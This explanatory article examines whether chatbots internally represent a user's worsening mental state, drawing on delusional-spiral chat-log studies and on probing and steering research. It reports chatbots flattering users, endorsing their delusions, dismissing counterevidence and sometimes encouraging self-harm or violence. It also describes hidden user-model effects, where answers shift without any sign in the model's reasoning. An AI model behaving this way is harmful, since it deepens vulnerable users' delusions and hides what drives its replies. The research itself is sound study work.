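# Do chatbots internally represent a user's deteriorating mental state?

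## What happens in a delusional spiral, and what can be seen inside the model?

A delusional spiral is a long conversation with a chatbot in which a user's false or grandiose beliefs grow while the chatbot affirms and elaborates them. A user may come to believe that the chatbot is conscious, or that the two of them have found a new law of physics. Press reports and lawsuits have linked such conversations to ruined careers and deaths, often under the label "AI psychosis".

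A chatbot of this kind runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. As it works, it computes millions of intermediate numbers, and researchers have found ways to interpret some of them. They can therefore ask whether those numbers contain information about the user's worsening state of mind and, if so, whether that information affects the replies.

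### The chat logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of spirals. It covers 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who said that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. The median conversation has 14 messages and the longest has 5,067. One person contributed 121,415 messages, nearly a third of the total. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly OpenAI's GPT-4o.

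A mistaken physics explanation from the chatbot led one user in the logs to believe they had invented a way to see into the future. The user decided to notify space agencies, and the chatbot flattered them for it. Another user brought articles and acquaintances' accounts as evidence that the chatbot was not sentient. The chatbot dismissed the evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress. One participant died by suicide while messaging.

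Delusional spirals often start with ordinary use. In *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who had been through one. Many had first used the chatbot for productivity or creative work, then drifted into emotional venting, role-play or developing an expansive theory with it. Stanford HAI's *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) describes how the chatbot then affirms or helps develop the user's grandiose or paranoid ideas, without the pushback that a friend or therapist would typically give. The delusions are often about the chatbot itself. Among 102 accounts of delusions that *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected from users and people close to them, 46.1% involved a belief that the AI was conscious.

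Moore and colleagues drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do in a message, and had a language model apply them to the logs. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, averaged across participants. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), which used a nearly identical set of logs, reports that chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages, compared with 15.3% for users.

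More than 70% of the chatbot messages were sycophantic. Sycophancy here means social sycophancy, the excessive affirmation of a user's feelings, actions or premises, rather than giving way on a fact, such as agreeing to a wrong date. Moore and colleagues counted six behaviours as sycophantic, including praise, claims that other people admire the user, and the dismissal of counterevidence. In 37.5% of their messages, again averaged across participants, the chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or the ideas under discussion ("You birthed the age of conscious emergence"). The 70% figure needs careful interpretation because the category also includes messages that only restate what the user said or offer reassurance, as good counsellors routinely do.

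The annotating model also tended to apply codes too often. In a check of 280 randomly chosen messages, it marked a code as present 49 times, while the majority of human raters did so 25 times. The percentages are therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

To estimate how users and chatbots influence each other, Mehta and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message raises the odds of further delusional messages from either party, with an effect that fades over the following turns. A version that let the chatbot influence the user fitted the logs much better than one that left this influence out. Users had a strong but brief effect on chatbots, with a half-life of about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on its own later messages had a half-life of two and a half turns, and on average it roughly tripled the odds that the next chatbot message would endorse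 a delusion. This evidence comes only from the timing of messages, since an experiment that fed people delusions would be unethical. Some third factor, such as a worsening illness, could produce part of the same pattern.

None of these figures gives a rate for chatbot users in general. Many of the 19 came from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them, and others came through media contacts or had already appeared in news stories. The researchers were looking for severe cases. Business Standard (2026) reported that OpenAI made the same point in a reply and added that the results do not reflect its newest models.

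OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that around 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. This is the company's own initial estimate, and it counts people in an apparent emergency whether or not the chatbot contributed to it. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reported on a review of health records at one large medical center that linked chatbots to worsening psychotic symptoms in a small fraction of mental health patients. Of those cases, 61% involved people in a first episode of psychosis.

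The affirming pattern also appears outside the extreme cases. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-world use, looked for conversations in which an assistant's replies could distort a user's view of reality. Sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism, ahead of false precision. In most groups of conversations, the distortion grew as the exchange went on.

### How a chatbot processes a conversation

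The model splits all the text so far, including the user's messages and the chatbot's replies, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every vector in two steps. First, attention brings in information from the vectors at earlier positions. Then a small network processes each vector separately. Both steps add their output to the existing vector, so it accumulates information as it passes through the layers.

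These vectors are the activations, one for each token at each layer. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector, or about 131,000 numbers per token.

Through attention, each token can draw on the tokens before it but not on those after it. The words "I can't do this any more" will therefore produce different activations after an hour of talk about a crossword than after an hour of talk about a divorce. Only the last position can draw on the entire conversation. The model uses the final vector at that position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If a model forms any running summary of the person it is talking to, the last position before the reply is a natural place to look for it.

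On each turn, a chatbot processes the whole conversation again, including its own earlier replies. If it has called someone a genius forty times, all forty statements are in its input when it writes the next message. This may explain the long-lasting self-influence that Mehta and colleagues measured, but their model uses only the messages and cannot confirm the explanation.

The language model stores no record of the user between turns. Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models calls the interface "stateless", meaning that the developer's software sends the full conversation again with every request. A newer option lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation briefly, so the software doesn't have to resend it. At message 500, everything the model has to go on comes from the text it is given, not from saved activations from message 50.

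Products built on these models add some memory across conversations. ChatGPT has saved memories, which are details the user has asked it to keep (OpenAI, *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*), and it can also draw on past chats. Since April 2025, according to OpenAI, it has also created its own memories in the background. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier signs of risk (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026). A separate model writes them, and the system keeps them for a limited time. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not delusions.

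All of these are notes or excerpts, so they presumably reach the model as more text. If someone has been getting worse over six weeks and forty separate chats, the model has only the current chat and whatever those notes or excerpts contain.

Because the activations depend only on the text and the model, anyone who has both can recompute them by running an old conversation through the model again. But getting both is difficult, because companies keep the internals of many commercial models private, and Moore and colleagues are not releasing their full logs, to protect the participants.

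### Reading activations and changing them

The standard instrument for reading activations is the linear probe, a simple formula that predicts some property from a single activation vector. Suppose a researcher has a few thousand messages that people have labelled as distressed or calm. The researcher runs each through the model, records the activation vector **h** at a chosen layer and token, and fits a list of weights **w** and a constant b so that

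prediction = **w** · **h** + b

comes out high for the distressed messages and low for the calm ones. The dot means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results.

For example, suppose the vectors have two numbers instead of thousands, with **w** = (1, −0.5) and b = −0.5. If a distressed message gives **h** = (2, 1), its score is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1. If a calm one gives **h** = (0.5, 2), its score is 0.5 − 1 − 0.5 = −1. The logistic function turns these scores into probabilities of distress, about 73% for the first message and 27% for the second. When a probe does well on messages it wasn't fitted on, the property is decodable, meaning that the activations contain the information in a form this simple formula can extract, though the model may or may not use it.

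Steering is the way to find out what happens when the activations change. The researcher picks a direction **v**, adds some multiple α of it while the model is writing, and compares the output with what the model writes otherwise:

**h′** = **h** + α**v**

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes a common way to compute **v**, which is to take the average activation over examples that show a concept and subtract the average over examples that do not. With only the two messages above as examples, **v** = (2, 1) − (0.5, 2) = (1.5, −1). Setting α = 1 moves the calm activation exactly to the distressed one. Setting α = 0.5 moves it halfway, to (1.25, 1.5), where the probe's score is 0 and its probability is 50%. A negative α moves it in the opposite direction.

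In this example, adding the "distress" direction changes the probe's score by simple arithmetic, so the text the model writes afterward is more informative. If its replies to a calm message become gentler and more careful when the researcher adds the direction, that is a reason to think the model uses the direction to produce its replies. The change also spreads because, as *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) notes, later tokens attend to the altered ones, and the changed words then become part of the context.

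The effect of steering also depends on its strength. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) steered models towards depression, joy and evil, and the probability that the concept appeared in the output followed an S-shaped curve as the steering strength, α, rose. The experiment changed the mood of the model's own writing, so it doesn't show whether a model separately represents the *user's* depression.

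Papers on probes and other detectors report their success in a handful of measures:

- **Sensitivity**, also called recall, is the share of true cases that the detector catches.
- **F1** combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged cases that are true, into one number (twice their product divided by their sum) that is high only when both are.
- **AUROC** is the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.
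- **R²**, for predictions of a quantity such as a distress rating, is the share of the variation in that quantity for which the predictions account.

In the chat-log study, for example, human raters found a code present in 191 of the 560 messages in the full check, and the annotating model caught 183 of these, a sensitivity of 0.96. It also flagged 116 messages that the humans had not, so its precision was 0.61 and its F1 was 0.75. Among the 280 messages drawn at random, where true cases were scarcer, precision was only 0.39.

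When cases are rare, even a fairly accurate detector can raise far more false alarms than correct ones. OpenAI compares its own detection problem to screening for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. A test that wrongly flags 1% of healthy people would raise about a hundred false alarms for each real case. A high AUROC doesn't rule this out, because AUROC doesn't depend on how rare the cases are.

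### Missing the trouble or failing to act on it

The logs contain 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. According to Moore and colleagues, the chatbot acknowledged the painful feelings in 66.2% of these cases. It discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in only 56.4%, and it encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. It did worse with the 82 messages about violence towards other people, discouraging violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraging it in 33.3%.

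A reply that mentions the user's pain is decent evidence that the pain affected the model's computation. A reply that doesn't mention it is much harder to interpret, because the model may have failed to represent the pain, or may have represented it without this changing the reply. The transcript is even less informative when a delusion grows slowly, because there may be no single alarming message to check the reply against.

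When a chatbot keeps agreeing with a user who is losing touch with reality, either the model failed to represent the user's state, or it represented that state but failed to act on it. Probes could in principle distinguish these two failures, given some agreement on what counts as representing a user's state. Nobody appears to have used them on transcripts of real delusional spirals so far, so the evidence has to come from related experiments.

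## What would show that a model represents a user's decline?

A hypothetical user, Ana, keeps a weather station as a hobby and discusses it with a chatbot in one long-running chat. In the first week she writes that she slept six hours and that her pressure readings show an odd repeating pattern, perhaps because of a faulty sensor. Two weeks later she is sleeping four hours and is sure the sensor isn't the cause. By week five she has slept two hours and doesn't feel she needs more. She says she knows what the pattern is but won't put it in writing because other people would want it. She never says that she is sad, frightened or unwell, and the chatbot calls her work remarkable every week.

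A clinician reading this chat might suspect the start of a manic episode. The claim that the model represents Ana's decline could mean three things, and each needs different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the text the model received contains signs of decline, which anyone can check by reading it. If Ana had opened a new chat each week and the product's memory notes had left out her sleep, that text would not have shown her decline.

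A stronger claim is that Ana's decline can be decoded from the model's activations. The strongest is that the model causally uses this information, so that changing it inside the model changes the reply. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, a 2026 paper on robot-control models, offers a measurable test of this. The researcher shifts an activation until the probe gives the reading a different input would have produced, then checks whether the model behaves as it does on that input. For Ana, this would mean shifting the week-five activations until the probe reads "well rested", then comparing the reply with the one the model writes when her messages say she slept eight hours.

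Information can be decodable from a model's internal activations without reaching its output. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked language models whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, and so did simple classifiers that counted short runs of words. The models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts in the wrong order. Laubrock describes a process in which the model first encodes the cues in a text and then turns that encoding into an answer, and either step can go wrong.

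### What else the probe might be reading

A probe may score highly because of what it learned in training rather than what the model represents. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this by assigning every word a random part of speech and training probes to predict these labels, which a probe could do only by memorising each word's label. A small neural network scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random ones, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. It was 26 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the neural network, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes.

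Random labels are less helpful for a property like Ana's decline. In *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, Belinkov notes that this control suits properties of single words and that it is unclear how to extend it to whole sentences, let alone to a five-week conversation. The control can also mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74% on random labels, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

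For distress, the more pressing worry is that a probe may detect only emotional vocabulary. Keeman (2026) points out in *AIPsy-Affect* that a probe that responds to "I am furious" may have picked up anger or only the word "furious". *AIPsy-Affect* addresses this with 192 short scenes that contain no emotion words, each paired with a neutral twin. In one, a father finds his daughter's college fund empty and his brother's signature on the withdrawal forms. In its twin, the fund has grown by four percent. A simple program that scores words as positive or negative still distinguished the two sets, because scenes of loss contain words like "death".

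A probe therefore needs a text-only baseline, a classifier trained on the same labels but given only the words. *Structured but Silent* (2026) made this comparison on 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording. Probes identified the targeted feature of what each request required in 79% of cases, compared with about 62% for text-only classifiers. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), probes beat the text baselines overall but lost narrowly on one type of reasoning step, which the baselines could recognize from stock phrases.

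A model computes its activations from the text, so a powerful enough text classifier could in principle match any probe of those activations. If a probe outperforms a word-counting classifier, that rules out only simple explanations for the probe's success. If the two perform equally well, that doesn't show that the model lacks the information, since both did well in Laubrock's study.

Ana's latest messages are her worst, so a probe that registered only the length of the chat would appear to track her decline. Single messages don't have this confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem with steps in a chain of reasoning. One of its controls shuffles the true labels among activations from the same position, so a probe can outperform the control only by using information other than position. The equivalent test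 for decline compares message 300 of Ana's chat with message 300 of chats whose users stayed well.

Two properties may also occur together so reliably in the training data that no probe could tell them apart. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game in which a model should report a secret bit (0 or 1) truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe for the true bit, fitted only on conversations with allies, got almost every comparison backwards on conversations with rivals (AUROC 0.006). A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation recovered the true bit from the same activations with an AUROC of 1, so the first probe's failure didn't mean that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it. The truth and the required answer are always identical with allies, so the first probe could have been detecting either one.

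A user's distress could be just as hard to separate from the comfort the model offers. In ordinary support conversations, distressed users mostly get comforting replies, so a probe meant to detect distress might instead detect that the model is about to write something comforting. In Ana's chat, the model is about to congratulate her, so the probe would read low, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model did not represent her state. To prevent this, the training data needs to include distressed users who get brisk answers and contented users who get comfort.

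The probe also has to work on kinds of conversation it wasn't fitted on. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the F1 of probes fitted on explicit statements about the user fell from about 0.98 to about 0.4 on natural conversation.

### Whose version of the user, and compared with when?

Ana might be ill, or she might be a novelist trying out a character. The language model has only her words, so its activations can't show which is true. They may still contain a user model, meaning whatever the language model encodes about the person it is talking to, whether true or false.

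The labels determine which of these a probe is tested against. If clinicians rate Ana's messages, the probe's score shows how well the activations track the state an expert would infer. If the labels come from the model's own answers to questions about her, the probe targets the model's belief, in the loose sense of what its answers imply about her. Holmov and colleagues used the model's answers because they wanted to study whom the model takes the user to be. Both sets of labels are useful for studying spirals, because a gap between them would be evidence that the model misreads the user.

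Star, Aquilina and Lin (2026) have come closest to a direct test in *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation*. They split 469 Reddit posts by people seeking support into fragments and fed the fragments, one per turn, to two small open-weight models (whose internals anyone can download). At each turn, a probe trained on labels from a language model classified the user's distress as none, mild, or moderate and above.

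The probe's readings matched the human rating of the post in 56.8% of turns and tended to be higher than the rating. When people rated a post as showing no distress, the probe agreed in only 17.6% of its turns. Star and colleagues interpret this as the model overestimating distress. They may be right, but a biased probe would produce the same numbers, and the human ratings describe whole posts rather than single turns. As the readings rose, the share of one model's replies that explained facts or skills fell from 35.8% to 8.3%. The researchers did not intervene on the activations, so the same words could have caused both the readings and the replies.

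Decline is a change over time, so a model could represent a user's distress at each turn without representing her decline. Suppose a probe gives Ana a higher distress reading every week. The researcher can plot the readings and see a decline, but the plot doesn't show that the model's activations at week five contain any information about how she was at week one.

To test that, write s_t for the user's state at message t and **h**_t for the activation at the last position before the reply. An ordinary probe predicts s_t from **h**_t. A decline probe has to predict the change,

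s_t − s_(t−k),

from **h**_t alone, among conversations that all end in the same state s_t. Compare Ana with Ben, who has slept two hours a night and been certain of his theory since his first message. Their chats are equally long and their final messages are identical. If a probe can tell Ana from Ben at that last position, the activations there carry some of her history.

Comparing readings across weeks is also difficult because a direction in the activations may not keep its meaning. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction that separated factual from non-factual answers. They then replayed a conversation about whether the model was conscious. The direction flipped for questions on that topic, so non-factual answers were classified as factual, while answers to basic science questions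 stayed roughly where they were.

If a distress direction did the same, a falling reading for Ana could mean that she was recovering, that the model had stopped tracking her state, or that the direction no longer represented distress. Refitting the probe every week isn't a safe fix, because when Jayabahu refitted a probe for each of 14 prompts, its AUROC ranged from 0.08 to 1, while a single frozen probe stayed above 0.87. Researchers could instead add test messages that express a known mental state at different points in the chat and check whether the frozen probe still classifies them correctly. These messages should be about Ana's weather station, because only answers related to the conversation flipped in Lampinen and colleagues' experiment.

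### Four ways to fail, and a view that needs none of them

If the signs are in the text and the chatbot still congratulates Ana, the model may have **missed** her state, so that nothing in its activations distinguishes her from a healthy hobbyist. It may have **misread** her state as something else, such as an inventor's excitement. It may have encoded her sleep loss in week three and **lost** that information by week five. Or it may have encoded her decline throughout but **not acted on it**.

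A rival view holds that a user can spiral even if the chatbot models them correctly. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), simulated users who weighed evidence perfectly still spiralled with a sycophantic chatbot, but almost never with an impartial one. On this view, the chatbot's agreement is enough to mislead Ana, whatever the model encodes about her. An impartial answer about her pressure readings could have helped even if the model had encoded nothing about her sleep.

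Probing, editing the prompt and steering should give different results in each case:

| What went wrong | Probing | Editing the prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | Ana's chat looks like that of a matched user who is well | Deleting her remarks about sleep changes nothing; stating the danger outright makes the reply careful | Her chat offers no decline signal to strengthen; a direction found in clearer cases may help |
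| Misread | A probe for another state, such as creative excitement, reads high | A sentence ruling out the wrong interpretation makes the reply careful | Weakening the wrong interpretation makes the reply careful |
| Lost | The reading is right soon after each sign, then fades | Repeating the old remarks near the end makes the reply careful | Restoring the earlier reading makes the reply careful |
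| Encoded but not acted on | The reading stays right to the end | Repeating the signs adds little | Strengthening the signal may change the reply or do nothing |
| Rival view: agreement is enough | Any reading is possible | Asking for an impartial assessment of her claim stops the spiral | Reducing agreement stops the spiral, even if the readings about Ana don't change |

Editing the prompt is the easiest of these methods and the only one that works on models whose internals are private, but the results can be ambiguous. If deleting Ana's remarks about sleep changes the reply, the remarks affected it, but perhaps because the model treated them as evidence of dedication rather than decline. The direction of the change can help identify this mistake, because the reply might become less enthusiastic when the edited prompt describes Ana as sleeping normally.

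A researcher looking for a misreading needs some idea of what the model has encoded instead. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, prompted models to describe what the user wanted, trained probes on those descriptions, and steered the models along the directions the probes found. For Ana, such a description might be "a creative person who wants encouragement". A probe for that idea could give a high score while a distress probe gives a low one.

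Steering results should be compared with the effects of random changes of the same size, because any large enough change can alter a model's output. When Holmov and colleagues added random vectors to one model, 27% of its answers about the user flipped.

A probe's direction can also mix information the model uses with information it doesn't use. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke down a probe for truth into many smaller features. Removing features that strongly affected both the probe and the model's answer flipped up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing features important only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. So a probe might track Ana's decline accurately even if most of the information it reads has little effect on the reply.

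A model may still use the information even if steering has no effect. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) reports that a probe detected a certain type of error in medical reasoning with 71.6% accuracy, modestly above the 66.7% from always guessing the more common class. None of 29 steering set-ups corrected the errors. Yet erasing the probe's direction made the model's medical answers 3.6 percentage points less accurate, while erasing random directions did no harm. The signal seems to be entangled with information the model needs for the task, so steering doesn't cleanly correct the errors.

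The failures can also combine. The model might encode Ana's sleep loss correctly, misread her certainty as enthusiasm, and act on neither. The rival view is also compatible with a misreading, since a model may agree with Ana *because* it has encoded her as someone who wants agreement. Evidence that reducing agreement stops spirals would show that a remedy doesn't require better user modelling, but it wouldn't explain why the model agreed so readily.

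### The direct test

The direct test would replay logs of real delusional spirals on an open-weight model, compare probe readings with clinicians' judgements, and then intervene on the model's activations. *DelusionEval* (2026) has already replayed 677 conversation histories from 18 people who reported delusional spirals, to measure how other models behaved. Running such histories through an open-weight model would also let researchers record its activations at every message.

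Clinicians would rate the user's messages one at a time, without seeing later ones, because knowing that the user ended up in hospital would bias their ratings of earlier messages. They would need separate scales for distress, conviction and signs such as sleep loss, because a distress scale alone would miss Ana, who feels wonderful. They should also separate present from past trouble, as the clinician-made labels in *CRADLE Bench* (2025) do, so that a user who mentions last year's breakdown doesn't count as declining now. Disagreement among the clinicians would limit how accurate any probe could appear.

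The number of people matters more than the number of messages. Moore and colleagues' logs are long, but they come from only 19 people. If messages from the same person appear in both the training and test data, a probe can score well by recognising that person's topics and style. Researchers would have to put all of each person's messages in one set or the other, which leaves very few independent cases. They would also need long conversations on similar topics from people who stayed well, and a check that a probe couldn't tell the two groups apart by wording alone. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) ran a similar check, comparing the vocabulary of 14,400 simulated user messages with and without delusional framing.

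Experiments also need to control for the chatbot's replies. In a spiral, the chatbot's praise may increase along with the user's conviction, so a probe meant to detect the user's decline could be detecting the praise instead. Replacing the chatbot's earlier replies with neutral ones, while leaving the user's messages unchanged, would show how much the probe's output depends on the original replies.

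At selected points the open-weight model would then write its own next reply under several conditions:

- with the transcript unchanged
- with the signs of decline removed
- with an explicit warning about the user's state added
- with steering along the probe's direction
- with steering of equal strength in a random direction

Clinicians would judge whether each reply was safe without knowing which condition produced it. Suppose the probe tracked the clinicians' earlier ratings in people whose data weren't used to fit it, and did so better than the text baselines, but the model still responded to the unchanged transcript with congratulations. That would be strong evidence that the model had encoded the decline without acting on it. The steering conditions would then show whether strengthening that information changes the reply.

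Even a clean result would apply only to the open-weight model, not to the chatbots in the original logs. Replaying another model's words may not distort the result much, since Lampinen and colleagues found that their factuality direction changed in similar ways whether the model had taken part in the conversation or had only received a script. But a replay can't show how Ana would have responded to a more careful reply, so it can test individual replies but not whether the spiral would have stopped.

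## Do models form an internal picture of who the user is?

The best evidence that language models represent their users is about traits that stay fixed during a conversation, such as gender, age, education and social class. These traits are easier to study than a decline like Ana's because a researcher can label them once, check the labels against a survey and expect them to stay correct for every message.

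### A dashboard for the user model

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for internal representations of a user's age, gender, education and class in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open-weight chatbot from Meta. They had language models play users with a given trait, which produced 13,900 conversations. They added the start of a sentence, such as "I think the gender of this user is", to the end of each conversation and trained linear probes to predict the trait from the activations at the last token. The probes identified the trait in 94% to 98% of new conversations of the same kind.

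To steer the chatbot's replies, the researchers trained a second set of probes at the end of the user's message, where the chatbot is about to respond to the request rather than name a trait. These probes identified the traits slightly less accurately than the first set but changed the replies more reliably. GPT-4 matched the steered replies to the intended kinds of user for 93% to 100% of the test questions, compared with 80% to 93% with the first set.

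Steering could even change the chatbot's factual claims. When a user asked how to get to Hawaii, the chatbot first offered both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set its representation of the user to low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights.

Chen and colleagues then built a dashboard, TalkTuner, that showed the probes' readings next to the chat and let people correct them. In a trial with 19 people, mostly students and researchers, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time after six turns. Averaged over all turns, they were more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). The dashboard wrongly classified one man who hadn't mentioned his gender as female, which explained why the chatbot kept suggesting dresses to him.

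The same group later reported similar directions in several other open-weight chatbots. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues also used causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an input's effect on the output passes through an internal representation. The analysis suggested that the chatbots' internal model of the user helps determine their replies.

### Traits the user never mentions

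A probe that classifies a user as wealthy when they mention a Rolls-Royce may have detected only the car. In *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*, a talk about the dashboard project, Viégas and Wattenberg (2024) described checking for this by comparing users who said they had a Rolls-Royce with users who said that George's friend had one. They repeated the comparison with other brands, down to Kia. If the probe detects the user's wealth, the brand should affect its output much more when the car belongs to the user.

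Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, built the distinction between the user and other people into their probes' training data. Their 2,500 prompts stated the user's gender, race and class and also mentioned someone different, such as a poor user's rich neighbour. The probes reached AUROCs above 0.98 on three larger open-weight models and above 0.92 on a much smaller one.

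The researchers then applied the same probes to prompts that gave only a name, a job or a personal taste. In one model, Magistral, the probes matched first names to the gender that US census records associate with them, with an AUROC of 0.989. In Qwen3 14B, the gender readings for 50 occupations followed the real share of women in each, with a rank correlation of 0.87 (1 would mean an identical ordering). Class readings followed wages less closely, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

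These readings are stereotypes. In OLMo, whose training text is public, they also tracked how often women appeared in each job in that text, which suggests the model learned the associations there. A model that encodes a nurse as female will often be right, but it has learned this about nurses in general, not about the nurse in the chat.

Such guesses can affect advice even when a chatbot declines to discuss them. GPT-5 refused more than 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman". Bouchaud and Ramaciotti then removed the statement of gender and put only the user's sport into the chatbot's memory notes. GPT-5 recommended the stereotypically male job in 82.7% of cases for sports associated with men, and in 62.5% for sports associated with women. They could measure only GPT-5's behaviour, because its activations are private.

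Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, connected the activations to the behaviour more directly. They used pairs of five-turn conversations on the same topics, one with hints about the user's race, gender or age and one without, both ending in a request for five films. For each pair they measured how far the hints had moved the activation at the last token:

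s = ‖**h**_hints − **h**_neutral‖ / ‖**h**_request‖

The double bars mean the length of a vector, and **h**_request is the activation for the film request alone. Where hints clearly changed the recommendations, conversations with a larger s generally had larger changes, with a correlation of up to 0.87. Hints that the user was White had no significant effect on the recommendations in any of the five models, and the correlation for those hints was at most 0.34.

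In three of the models, the researchers then removed the average direction of the movement while the model was writing. This reduced the effect of the hints, often more than telling the model to ignore demographics did. But when a conversation contained hints about two traits, removing the influence of one without affecting the other worked only for some models and traits.

Hints can also override what a user has said. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) criticised Chen and colleagues' role-played conversations for conveying traits mostly through stereotypes, which makes it impossible to isolate the effect of the stereotypes. They instead built 14,000 conversations from templates. In each, a simulated user either stated a trait or left it out, then asked for advice on food, drinks, hobbies or character traits over six rounds.

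When the topics were neutral, probes on Llama 3.1 8B still identified the stated trait more than 90% of the time at the end of the conversation, but on OLMo 2 7B, accuracy for age fell to 67%. When the topics were stereotypical of another gender, all three models tested made some assumptions that contradicted what the user had said. Steering along the probe's direction moved the representation back towards the stated identity. So even when a trait is fixed and the user states it plainly, a small model can lose that information within six rounds, or later cues can override it.

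### Decoding the user model in plain language

A linear probe covers only the trait its designer chose. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), from the research group Transluce, describes a more flexible decoder. The decoder is a language model trained to take in another model's activations and answer ordinary questions about them, such as which country that model assumes the user lives in.

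The training labels came from the first model's behaviour. If someone asks where to renew a driving licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, it has treated the user as living in Japan. Choi and colleagues call this a revealed belief. They generated hidden instructions that indicated the user's value for one of 80 attributes, paired them with questions whose answers depended on that attribute, and kept the pairs where the model's answer fitted that value. This left 78,964 examples for Llama 3.1 8B and 109,514 for Llama 3.1 70B.

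The decoder starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a row of question marks and a question. The researchers replace the question marks with the activations from the user's message, then train the decoder to give the answer that fits the model's behaviour.

The decoder was tested on PRISM, a set of real conversations with people who had also filled in a survey. For the 8B model, it identified the user's actual gender in 61% of cases, compared with 56% when the model was asked directly. The decoder agreed with the model's revealed belief more often, in 73% of cases, and predicted that belief better than a linear probe trained on the users' real gender. For the 70B model, the decoder was right in 47% of cases, compared with 26% for an open question and 6% for a multiple-choice one.

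These scores are modest for a trait with two common values, probably because ordinary chats contain few clues to gender. Direct questions often worked well for other attributes, but Choi and colleagues suggest that gender is more controversial for a model to state. The decoder may therefore help most where the model avoids answering. A user's mental health could be another subject that models avoid, but Choi and colleagues didn't test it.

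A model's picture of the user can also influence its answers without appearing in its written reasoning. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues told 24 models that the user was a particular well-known AI researcher. Most then reported less confidence that they would stick to their own decisions. The latest GPT and Claude models mentioned recognising the user in fewer than 3% of their reasoning traces, although their answers still shifted.

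Choi and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the information their decoder reads. They adjusted the activations in 20 small steps until the decoder gave a different answer about the user, then put the altered activations back into the model. When the decoder read every layer, the model's behaviour usually changed to match the new answer. When it read only one middle layer, its answer changed but the model's behaviour changed much less.

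In a second test, the researchers strengthened 14 neurons (single units inside the network) that they had linked to France. The model became more likely to give France as the user's country, and the decoder's answers shifted the same way, although the decoder had not been trained on edits of this kind.

Transluce introduces the work with the example of an assistant that infers a user is paranoid and then reinforces the user's unfounded fears. The tests covered attributes such as gender, age, country, religion and occupation, so this example is only an illustration. It still matters for spirals, because a chatbot could correctly detect a user's state, use it to shape the reply, and make the user worse.

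*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) applies a related method to Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model from Anthropic. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, a second tries to rebuild the activation from that description, and both are trained to make the rebuilt activation accurate. The descriptions include traits such as the user's gender or occupation when the context implies them.

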